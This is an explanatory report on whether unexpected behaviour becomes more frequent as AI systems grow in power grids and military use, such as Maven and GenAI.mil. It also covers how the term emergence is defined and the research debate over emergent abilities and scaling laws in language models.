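# AI in critical infrastructure and defence: does unexpected behaviour become more frequent as systems grow?

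## What the claim says and how it could be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to run critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, communications and finance. Armed forces use AI to process data and to operate uncrewed vehicles and weapons. These AI systems are becoming larger, more numerous and more closely connected, and many engineers and analysts expect this growth to make unexpected behaviour more frequent and more varied. That expectation combines several claims, because "growth" can mean that a model gets bigger or that it is used more, and "more frequent" can mean a higher chance that a single use goes wrong or a larger number of incidents in a year. The chance per use can fall while the number of incidents per year rises.

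### The claim in defence and in infrastructure

In defence, the worry is how AI behaves outside the test range. Daniel Trusilo (2022), in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series of posts on military uses of AI, wrote that complex systems with AI in them are "likely to present emergent behavior" in a real conflict. He means behaviour that comes from interactions between the parts of a system and is hard to predict from the individual parts, as when thousands of ants, each doing something simple, build an elaborate nest. NATO and several defence ministries have adopted ethical principles that call for AI people can understand, and he is concerned that these principles are harder to meet when a system departs from what its operators expect.

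Trusilo does not claim that such behaviour becomes more frequent as systems grow. He also does not treat it as always bad, since the individual drones in a swarm may become harder to predict while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025), from Finabel, a European body for cooperation between armies, likewise states that connected systems may develop emergent behaviours that improve operations or have unintended consequences.

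The claim about infrastructure is stronger. The UK's National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the government on long-term infrastructure needs, commissioned two university reviews of emergent behaviour for a study of resilience. *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems* (Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan, 2020) comes closest to asserting a trend. It describes a "growing class" of unwanted, improbable outcomes whose causes nobody could have imagined or predicted. In these failures, the whole system fails even though every component works within its design limits. The review gives three explanations. Components have become more dependent on systems outside the operator's control, such as a power grid that also has other demands to meet, natural hazards exceed what the designers allowed for, and people react in ways nobody expected. The second and third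 explanations don't involve growth in the system.

Naghshbandi and colleagues do not quantify "growing" where they use the word. They chose their five case studies to illustrate the phenomenon, so the cases cannot show whether it is spreading. In the companion review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) found plenty of theory and many simulated failures, but relatively few sources that identify real infrastructure failures as emergent. The trend therefore began as a plausible expert judgement.

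### Two meanings of "emergent"

These writers take the term "emergent behaviour" from the study of complex systems, where it means behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone. Market prices are a standard example.

Research on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, uses the term differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) applies it to abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Researchers still dispute how suddenly these abilities appear. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes much confusion among journalists and legislators to these two usages.

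An emergent ability belongs to a single model, so a developer can look for it in bench tests. Emergent behaviour may arise even when every model involved is unremarkable. For example, a hundred households might use simple charging programs that all respond to the same electricity price. Each program does what its designer intended, but the neighbourhood's demand still jumps at the same moment every night.

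Either kind of emergence can also occur without surprising anyone. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that in complexity science emergence often makes prediction easier. An engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure, without tracking its molecules. They object to calling behaviour emergent on the basis of sudden jumps or observers' surprise. Carhart and colleagues give an everyday example. Heating a house takes two or more of the gas, water and electricity systems working together, so the warmth is in a sense emergent, but engineers planned it and nobody is surprised by it. A count of emergent behaviours would therefore consist largely of intended ones.

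### Surprise depends on who is predicting

Surprise is behaviour that the people responsible for a system did not predict, so it depends on what they knew as well as on the system. Carhart and colleagues quote the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued that if knowledge of the parts were complete, prediction of the whole could be complete too, and nothing would "emerge". Knowledge is rarely complete, so new properties keep appearing. But Carhart and colleagues add that behaviour which defied prediction twenty years ago may now be predictable with better sensors and more computing power.

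In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for emergence based on surprise, which *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) recounts. The observer knows the design fully, but describes the running system in a different language from the one the designer used to specify it. Emergence is present if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. The test thus excludes surprise that comes from not knowing the design. A later mathematical treatment, *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), also finds that emergence can depend on the observer, since a sequence of events that appears emergent to one need not appear so to another. If a finite amount of information is enough to compute the behaviour, an observer who acquires that information is no longer surprised.

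*A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* calls the use of surprise as a criterion highly controversial, mainly because writers mean different things by the word. Carhart and colleagues report that some scientists prefer to speak of novelty, arguing that a natural phenomenon cannot depend on somebody's ignorance. This objection may well be right about physics, but it matters less to someone who runs a substation, because operators prepare for what they have predicted, and their ignorance is part of the hazard.

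Surprises can therefore become less frequent without any change to the system. Suppose an AI controller disconnects a substation whenever two particular alarms coincide, and nobody knows this. The first disconnection is a surprise. If an engineer had already found the combination in a simulation, the disconnection would have been a known behaviour with a procedure for handling it. It could become a surprise again if the engineer retired and nobody else knew about it.

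Forecasts of AI progress show that surprise can shrink while models improve. CSET describes forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 the participants badly underestimated how well language models would perform on certain tasks a year later. Their forecasts in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate, though two rounds are not much evidence.

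Carhart and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which research can reduce, from uncertainty caused by randomness, which it cannot. A team may know that a device fails at random about once in 10,000 operations and still be unable to say which operation will fail. It seems reasonable to call such a failure a surprise only if the team missed the possibility or misjudged its frequency. Carhart and colleagues call an event "unanticipated" if nobody recognised that it was possible, and "unexpected" if people knew it was possible but underestimated its probability.

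They also describe a problem with counting surprises afterwards. Investigators look for a clear chain of cause and effect, and once they have written one down, the event seems foreseeable. A fair count needs predictions that operators recorded before the system went into service.

### Five kinds of scale

"Scale" can mean any of five quantities, and each could produce surprise by its own route.

- Model size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a model, and it usually rises along with training data and computing power. A larger model may have abilities that its developers never thought to test, because smaller models lacked them.
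- Task length is the number of steps a system takes before it finishes or a person checks it. It matters most for agents, AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, since every step can take them further from the situations their developers tried out.
- Volume of use is how often people or other programs call on a system. Behaviour too rare to appear in a test may appear once the system has been used enough.
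- The number of interacting parts covers models, agents, devices and people. Possible combinations of behaviour multiply faster than the parts do, and no team can examine them all.
- The degree of coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part affects the others. With tight coupling, a small fault can spread before anyone has understood it.

Several of these tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a given surprise. They can also move in opposite directions. For example, a company that replaces six small models with one large model increases model size but reduces the number of interacting parts.

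A change of technique can also look like an effect of scale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that autonomous systems have long existed, but that earlier ones were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules. If an operator replaces a rule-based controller with one that learned from data and then sees more unexpected behaviour, the increase may be due entirely to the new method.

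### Four ways of counting

Even with the kind of scale settled, four different things could grow: the number of distinct kinds of surprise, the rate of surprises per use, the total number of events, and their severity. The rate and the total are the easiest pair to confuse. If *p* is the chance of a surprise in one use and *N* is the number of uses, the expected total is

*E* = *p* × *N*.

Suppose an AI system schedules repairs on a network, and once in 10,000 uses it does something its operators did not predict. With 1 million uses a year, they should expect 100 surprises. The developer then improves the system until the rate falls to 1 in 100,000. Because the system is better, more people adopt it and use grows to 100 million a year, which raises the expected number of surprises to 1,000 a year.

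So the rate has fallen by nine-tenths while the total has risen tenfold. A person who makes one request faces a tenth of the old risk, but the office that handles incidents has ten times the work, so their accurate accounts could seem to contradict each other. The total rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. In this example, keeping the total at 100 would have required a rate of 1 in a million.

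Changes in severity can reverse the conclusion again. If the average loss per event fell from £10,000 to £500 over the same period, the total loss would halve, from £1 million to £500,000, even with ten times as many events. But an average is a poor guide when a few events cause most of the damage. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that complex systems are especially prone to such tail risks, meaning rare outcomes with very large harm. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Anticipate, React, Recover* (2020), the final report of its resilience study, concluded that UK infrastructure had mostly withstood recent shocks and that many failures had moderate rather than catastrophic effects. This is good evidence about severity over a few years, but the argument about tail risks makes it less reassuring. It also does not show whether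 the variety of possible failures was growing.

Distinct kinds of unexpected behaviour are the hardest to count. A thousand events may come from one fault, which engineers can fix once, or from a thousand different faults that each need their own fix. The count depends partly on how finely people sort the events. Two wrong repair orders might count as one kind because both sent a crew to the wrong place, or as two because the software went wrong for different reasons. A kind also stops being a surprise once the operators learn to expect it. In the repair example, staff who read their own incident reports might find most of the 1,000 events familiar by the summer. A yearly count therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as what the operators had predicted on the first day.

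### Three positions

The view that larger systems produce more surprises draws on complexity theory. Kolt and colleagues accept that a model's average training error falls predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power. But they regard the specific capabilities the model will gain as highly unpredictable, and they think these can appear suddenly. They add that closer connections between AI and other systems create more ways for problems to spread. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply similar reasoning to electricity, with scenarios in which AI agents that trade power begin to herd together or tacitly collude. The scenarios show how this could happen but do not measure how often it does, so they are more relevant to the number of conceivable kinds of surprise than to any rate.

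Others expect larger models to become more predictable, and their main evidence is scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error or performance from its size, data or computing power. CSET explains that the ability to predict internet text improves smoothly with scale, and that performance on many other tasks tends to improve with it. It does not conclude that unexpected behaviour will disappear, because performance on single tasks improves less smoothly than the average, and simple techniques that people discover after training can raise a model's abilities dramatically. The disagreement with Kolt and colleagues is therefore largely about what one needs to predict. Someone who runs a control room has to deal with each response, and a model's response to one unusual input can be hard to predict even when its average performance over a large body of text is steady.

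In the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", a system's structure matters more than its size. Arup's *Digitally Connected Infrastructure System Resilience* (2017), a literature review that Tom Dolan of University College London wrote for the National Infrastructure Commission, sets out the theory. Perrow looked for two features: interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody anticipates, and tight coupling, where processes run fast and operators cannot stop them or isolate the failing part. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safety devices. If either is missing, such accidents are not inevitable, however large the system is. On this account, adding parts increases the danger if they bring hidden interactions or use up slack, and a compact plant could be more dangerous than a sprawling network.

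Perrow did not expect these accidents to be common. He thought most accidents are plain component failures, and that people could prevent most of those if they tried harder. His theory also sets no timescale, so an engineer can use it to compare two designs but not to predict how many surprises will occur in the next ten years.

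## How AI is used in infrastructure and defence, and how fast it is growing

AI use is growing quickly in both infrastructure and defence, although the most detailed public figures come from the US military. The largest models in service are general language models like those behind chatbots, and they mostly advise people. AI that controls equipment without human approval tends to do a narrow task, such as adjusting the heating in an office building. But software designers keep shortening the gap between advice and the action that follows it, so these two uses are less distinct than they sound.

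### Advising and acting

A wrong forecast does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas a wrong command may already have opened a circuit breaker. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on robots and other physical AI in critical infrastructure, describe four ways of dividing the work between people and machines:

- Fully automated: the system acts within preset safety limits, and no person takes a routine part.
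- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can take over.
- Human in the loop: the system cannot take a high-impact action until a person approves it.
- Human in command: people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only inside them.

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend full automation for jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because a person is too slow. They recommend requiring a person's approval before service is restored after a failure, since a mistake could do serious harm. They expect one operator to use several of these arrangements at once, but they do not count how many operators have chosen each.

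An AI system with a human in the loop is formally an adviser. The protection this gives depends on whether the person has enough time and information to disagree with the system. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a steady stream of alerts and suggestions can overload operators, who may then respond late or misread something important.

### Power grids

Much of the AI in power grids is used to make forecasts or detect faults. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in current use. One forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw. The other detects unusual movements in market prices. Both produce information for people to act on.

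Most of the methods ERCOT describes for the wider industry are specialised and far smaller than a language model. Linear regression fits a line through past data, so an operator can estimate demand from the temperature and the time of day. A random forest combines many simple decision trees to predict when equipment will fail. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal grid readings, so if it rebuilds a new reading badly, something is probably wrong. ERCOT is more cautious about language models, which were trained on little specialist data and do not reliably produce answers consistent with the physics of a grid. It considers them promising "supportive tools" under expert oversight.

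*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities also use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit have limited wider use. One expert told the publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would also struggle to count unexpected outputs, because it could not tell them from reasonable responses to bad data.

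Language models in control rooms are used mainly to read alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, offers a tool called aLLarMa for anyone to test. According to EPRI (2026), it picks out and summarises the critical alarms, and operators can ask it questions in plain English. NLR, a US national laboratory, has built a similar assistant that runs on a utility's own premises. These tools take in data from operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor or drive physical equipment. Their output goes to an operator, so a wrong answer can affect the equipment only if the operator acts on it.

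The more ambitious projects are still at the research stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes work by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services on tools that combine language models with knowledge of how electricity flows. The researchers will test the tools in the laboratory's own operating centre and want them to support human oversight without overloading operators with information.

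The US Department of Energy announced another group of projects in July 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. They include "grid foundation models", large models that learn from voltages, power and frequency instead of text. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said these could finish a study of a new data centre's grid connection in minutes, where current methods take months or years. ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on the same planning problem, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026). In planning work, engineers still have time to check a result before anyone builds anything.

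AI that acts directly on the grid has a narrower role. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that AI is helping to create a grid that runs second by second, faster than its operators can respond. It also describes two uses on the customer's side of the meter: continually adjusting heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and moving demand to cheaper hours, for example by waiting until evening to start a washing machine. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the building controllers more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A single controller can act without anyone's approval, though it could do little damage.

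Adoption figures for grids are much less informative than these descriptions. E.DSO, the association of companies that run Europe's local electricity networks, found that 85% of them had AI projects and that all of them used AI at least in part, according to 24tv.ua's *У ДТЕК довірять частину роботи штучному інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report from 2026. But "use" can mean minor tasks. According to the same report, DTEK, whose networks supply 5.1 million Ukrainian households, was planning a telephone bot to take meter readings and software to read meters from photographs, alongside load forecasting. All of Europe's network companies could therefore use AI while very few let it control switches. In New York, an audit of utilities' use of AI cited risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which suggests that use is growing but gives no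 rate.

### Transport and robots

Vendors make larger claims about transport. Air Space Intelligence (2026), a Boston company, says its platform "already manages over 40% of all US air traffic at major airlines". The claim appeared in a press release announcing decision-support software for National Grid, an electricity and gas utility in the north-eastern United States. The software will test millions of planning scenarios and recommend actions to staff. The company does not explain what "manages" means, but if the platform plays the same role at airlines, it gives advice on many flights without controlling any of them.

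Sharma and Pursiainen describe flying, floating and crawling robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines, offshore wind farms and water systems. A person or software must steer these robots. Many of them build a map as they move and work out their position on it by matching current sensor readings with landmarks they recorded earlier. A wrong match can make both the map and the position inaccurate, and the error may grow as the robot continues. The software that does this is specialised for one task and doesn't need a language model.

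### Finding targets: the Maven Smart System

The best-documented military case is the Maven Smart System, a US intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command used the system by March 2026. In September, a senior official put the number of users at more than 100,000.

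*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven uses several kinds of model in finding and striking a target. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise particular objects in images, find possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video and draw a yellow box around each. A person checks these labels. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same platform.

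A language model works alongside these steps. It answers questions, suggests courses of action and can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude had done this work up to the time CSIS wrote. In 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over the terms of use, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and required its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it. Such a change matters when counting unexpected behaviour, because operators would have to learn how a new model behaves even if no part of Maven had grown.

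Maven advises and a person orders the strike, but the pace of the strikes makes this arrangement less reassuring. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day. The public figures do not include how many people shared the work, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time people spent on each target.

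In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But CSIS doesn't give an error rate for the detections or say how often people reject them, and those figures would show the chance of a surprise per use.

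Staff also build new tools quickly inside Maven. Data specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, made about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war, aiming for a working version of each within 24 hours. About half were still in use months later. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* took these figures from a DefenseScoop interview with the command's data chief and found no independent confirmation. One app summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four to five people for hours. The apps the official described all give people information, though he said that details of many others are classified.

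The drones described here mostly supply video to vision models. In one Palantir demonstration, an AI agent used detections from drone sensors to suggest what to do next. Drones that choose their own route or target are different because nobody can approve their actions if they lose their radio link. Swarms are more complicated still, since each drone also responds to its neighbours. The Pentagon's figures for Maven count people with access to a platform, so they cannot show whether autonomous drones or swarms are becoming more common.

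### Language models for military staff

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was also giving 3 million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). These large general models mostly do office work. Staff told reporters that the service was useful for memos, slides and award nominations (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*). Some staff doubted that it could do much more, and some officials worried about invented answers and leaks of sensitive information.

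OpenAI's February 2026 announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million" personnel. The Pentagon counted just over one million unique users that month, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The larger figure appears to be the number of people with access.

Staff can also build agents on the platform. In April 2026 an official said staff had built 100,000 in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) put the number at "hundreds of thousands". About a week later, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the head of the same office had said "more than 100,000". The larger figure may include agents that people made once and abandoned, but the Pentagon has not said how it counts them.

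Agents have also begun to help run the Pentagon's computer systems. Edwards describes a pilot in which they automate parts of the approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Stanley gave the example of writing the long compliance documents that staff otherwise type out each time. An agent that drafts a document is still an adviser, but if a reviewer misses a mistake, unsafe software could get onto the network.

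### Growth along each kind of scale

Use has clearly grown. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. Palantir claims the number doubled every six months for over two years. The official figures fit that claim up to January, after which doubling took up to eight months. The Marine Corps has since opened Maven to all its commands, and officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

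GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew faster. The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on the platform by June, its technology chief said (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This weekly count is a stricter measure than the earlier totals, which include anyone who had ever tried it.

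Prompts are a better measure of exposure than people. In May 2026 the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, as CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported. That comes to about 44 prompts per person in a little over five months, or roughly two a week, so many of those users were probably occasional ones. Even so, if one answer in 100,000 surprised somebody, 57 million prompts would produce 570 surprises. (The rate is invented, since the Pentagon has published no real one.)

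Growth in model size is harder to document, because the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not publish the number of parameters in their leading models. An organisation that used only forecasting or vision models and then adds a language model has certainly acquired a much larger model. In the cases described here, the language model was added to give advice, and the controllers in buildings and the mapping software in robots may be no larger than before.

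The figures for agents also don't show how long their tasks are. An agent that fetches one document counts the same as one that works through 50 steps before anyone looks at the result. Agents may take on longer tasks on the grid too, since one of the Energy Department's awards went to EPRI for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local networks.

The number of interacting parts has risen in some ways and fallen in others. Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the figure has risen significantly since. But Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" separate computer systems, according to Stanley in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Counting the agents on GenAI.mil adds a huge number of parts, but if most of them work for one person on one kind of document, few of them interact and the total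 overstates the complexity.

Military systems have probably become more tightly coupled, though the evidence is descriptive. Before Maven, people moved detections by hand from one system to the next, which was slow but gave them several chances to notice a mistake. Stanley now wants a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions and actions, and the Pentagon is adding logistics, supply chains and budgets to the same platform. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Allies are joining too, and Japanese personnel used Maven for the first time in 2026, through a network that US forces in the Pacific share with partners, according to UA.News' *US Command Says It Has a Common Operational Picture with Partners*, which summarised a Breaking Defense report.

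Officials present these connections as improvements, and they clearly make the work faster. But according to Perrow's theory, this kind of growth is also dangerous. One program can now carry a mislabelled building from a satellite image to a list of strike options, and the only person required to check it may have hundreds more to check that day.

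## Whether larger models gain abilities nobody predicted

When a utility or military command replaces its language model with a larger one, the developer can usually predict the new model's average error. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often larger models gain particular skills that nobody predicted.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, about 0.11 if *p* was 0.9, and zero if the prediction was perfect. Developers average this loss over a large body of text.

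In a simple form, a scaling law fitted to such averages gives the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters as

*L* = (*c* / *N*)ᵃ,

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Take *a* = 0.1, an invented value. Every tenfold increase in size then multiplies the loss by about 0.79, whether the model grows from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. On a graph with logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, so a developer can train a few cheap models, extend the line and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. Curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

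The line holds only under certain conditions. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare model size, training data and computing power to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, so the loss cannot keep falling for ever.

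### Predictable averages and unpredictable skills

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, focused mainly on how a steady trend in average loss can hide abrupt changes in single skills, much as a season's average temperature is easier to predict than one day's weather. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. If addition problems made up one token in a million of the text used to measure loss, a model could go from always failing at them to always succeeding with almost no change in the average.

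OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 in several sizes, and only the largest was good at three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. All its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. But the sizes tested are far apart, so these figures cannot show whether the skills arrived all at once or gradually over a tenfold increase in size.

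A model can also have a skill for a long time before anyone discovers it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players discovered that the right inputs could make it discuss any topic. An assistant that summarises control-room alarms may also have abilities unrelated to alarms if its makers built it on a general model. Ganguli and colleagues think larger models are harder to characterise because they have more abilities to discover. They give examples but do not measure this across model sizes.

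### The list of emergent abilities

Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases like these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They counted an ability as emergent if models performed no better than chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, counts 137 abilities on their list.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different one. Google then built PaLM, which kept the same basic design but had 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. This is closer to a real surprise than most entries on the list, because experts had already published a different explanation for GPT-3's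 failure.

Some of the entries are techniques, such as training a model on tasks phrased as instructions. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at about 68 billion, so an engineer who tried it on a small model would reasonably have given up.

Some later models had lower thresholds than those Wei and colleagues first found. Other researchers soon got similar instruction-following from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, had not, though each had more than twice as many parameters. Better training data may explain this, but nobody has tested each difference separately because doing so would cost too much. Model size is therefore a rough guide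 to when an ability will appear, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

### How the scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues had warned that a strict scoring rule can disguise gradual progress. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this the main explanation. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only if all *k* of its tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of success is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*ᵏ. For an answer of 10 tokens:

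| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, while the success rate rises more than eightfold. Someone who saw only the middle column might think the model had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption isn't strictly true, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

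"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability could result from how answers are scored. The researchers gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under all-or-nothing scoring, ability seemed to jump suddenly in the larger models. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. The researchers then added more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Short tests can easily miss such low success rates, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

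"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had found on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the expected text exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model's top choice is correct and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They could also make abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

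Schaeffer concluded from this that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", as he told Stanford HAI in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). His claim goes further than the experiments, because a smooth curve gives warning only if somebody is already measuring the right thing. Wei and colleagues had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

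### Why an operator may still need the all-or-nothing score

Partial credit makes sense for a researcher studying how a model improves, but less sense for someone who has to use the answer. Suppose a model drafts a ten-step switching plan to isolate a power line so that a crew can work on it. If nine steps are right but the tenth leaves the line live, the plan is dangerous, and the operator should score it as a failure.

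For this operator, the jump from 11% to 90% is real. A tool that was useless last year now works most of the time, and staff may start to trust it before anyone has decided whether they should. The same arithmetic applies to harmful skills. A model that gets each step of a ten-step cyberattack right 80% of the time will usually fail to complete the attack, so a tester who records only completed attacks could easily conclude that the danger is remote.

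The metric argument is most useful here for forecasting. A tester who scores each step can see progress long before whole plans succeed. If the error per step fell from 20% to 10% with the last upgrade, and the tester expects it to halve again, the next model should complete about 60% of ten-step plans. That forecast could be wrong, but it is much better than extrapolating from a success rate that has been near zero for years. The method also depends on knowing which task to break into steps, so it offers little protection against a skill nobody has thought of.

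### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some jumps in ability remain even under a less strict score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions. All three began to improve only once the models' loss had fallen below a certain point. This conflicts with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the Brier score removed such jumps, though the two results come from different models and tests.

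A threshold in loss is in some ways easier to plan for than a threshold in size, because a developer who knows it can use a scaling law to predict which future model will cross it. But developers can only find the threshold after a model has crossed it.

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that some scientists also doubted that the choice of metric fully explained emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) agrees that continuous measures are needed and still finds discontinuous behaviour, in models much smaller than commercial ones. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

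### Luck in training

When training begins, software fills the model's parameters with random numbers and shuffles the training data. A number called the seed determines both, so two models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same settings, will differ if their seeds differ. Large training runs are so expensive that published scaling graphs usually show only one run per size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models getting most sums right and others almost none. A graph with one model per size could therefore show a sudden jump with one random seed and a steady climb with another.

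The underlying change was mostly gradual. If the share of successful models rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four sizes, the most common result switches from failure to success between the second and third sizes, even though the share rises by the same amount at each step. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt threshold at three layers, where successful models first appeared, but this was at a smaller size than the jump that a typical graph would show. The clusters also remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on loss, so strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

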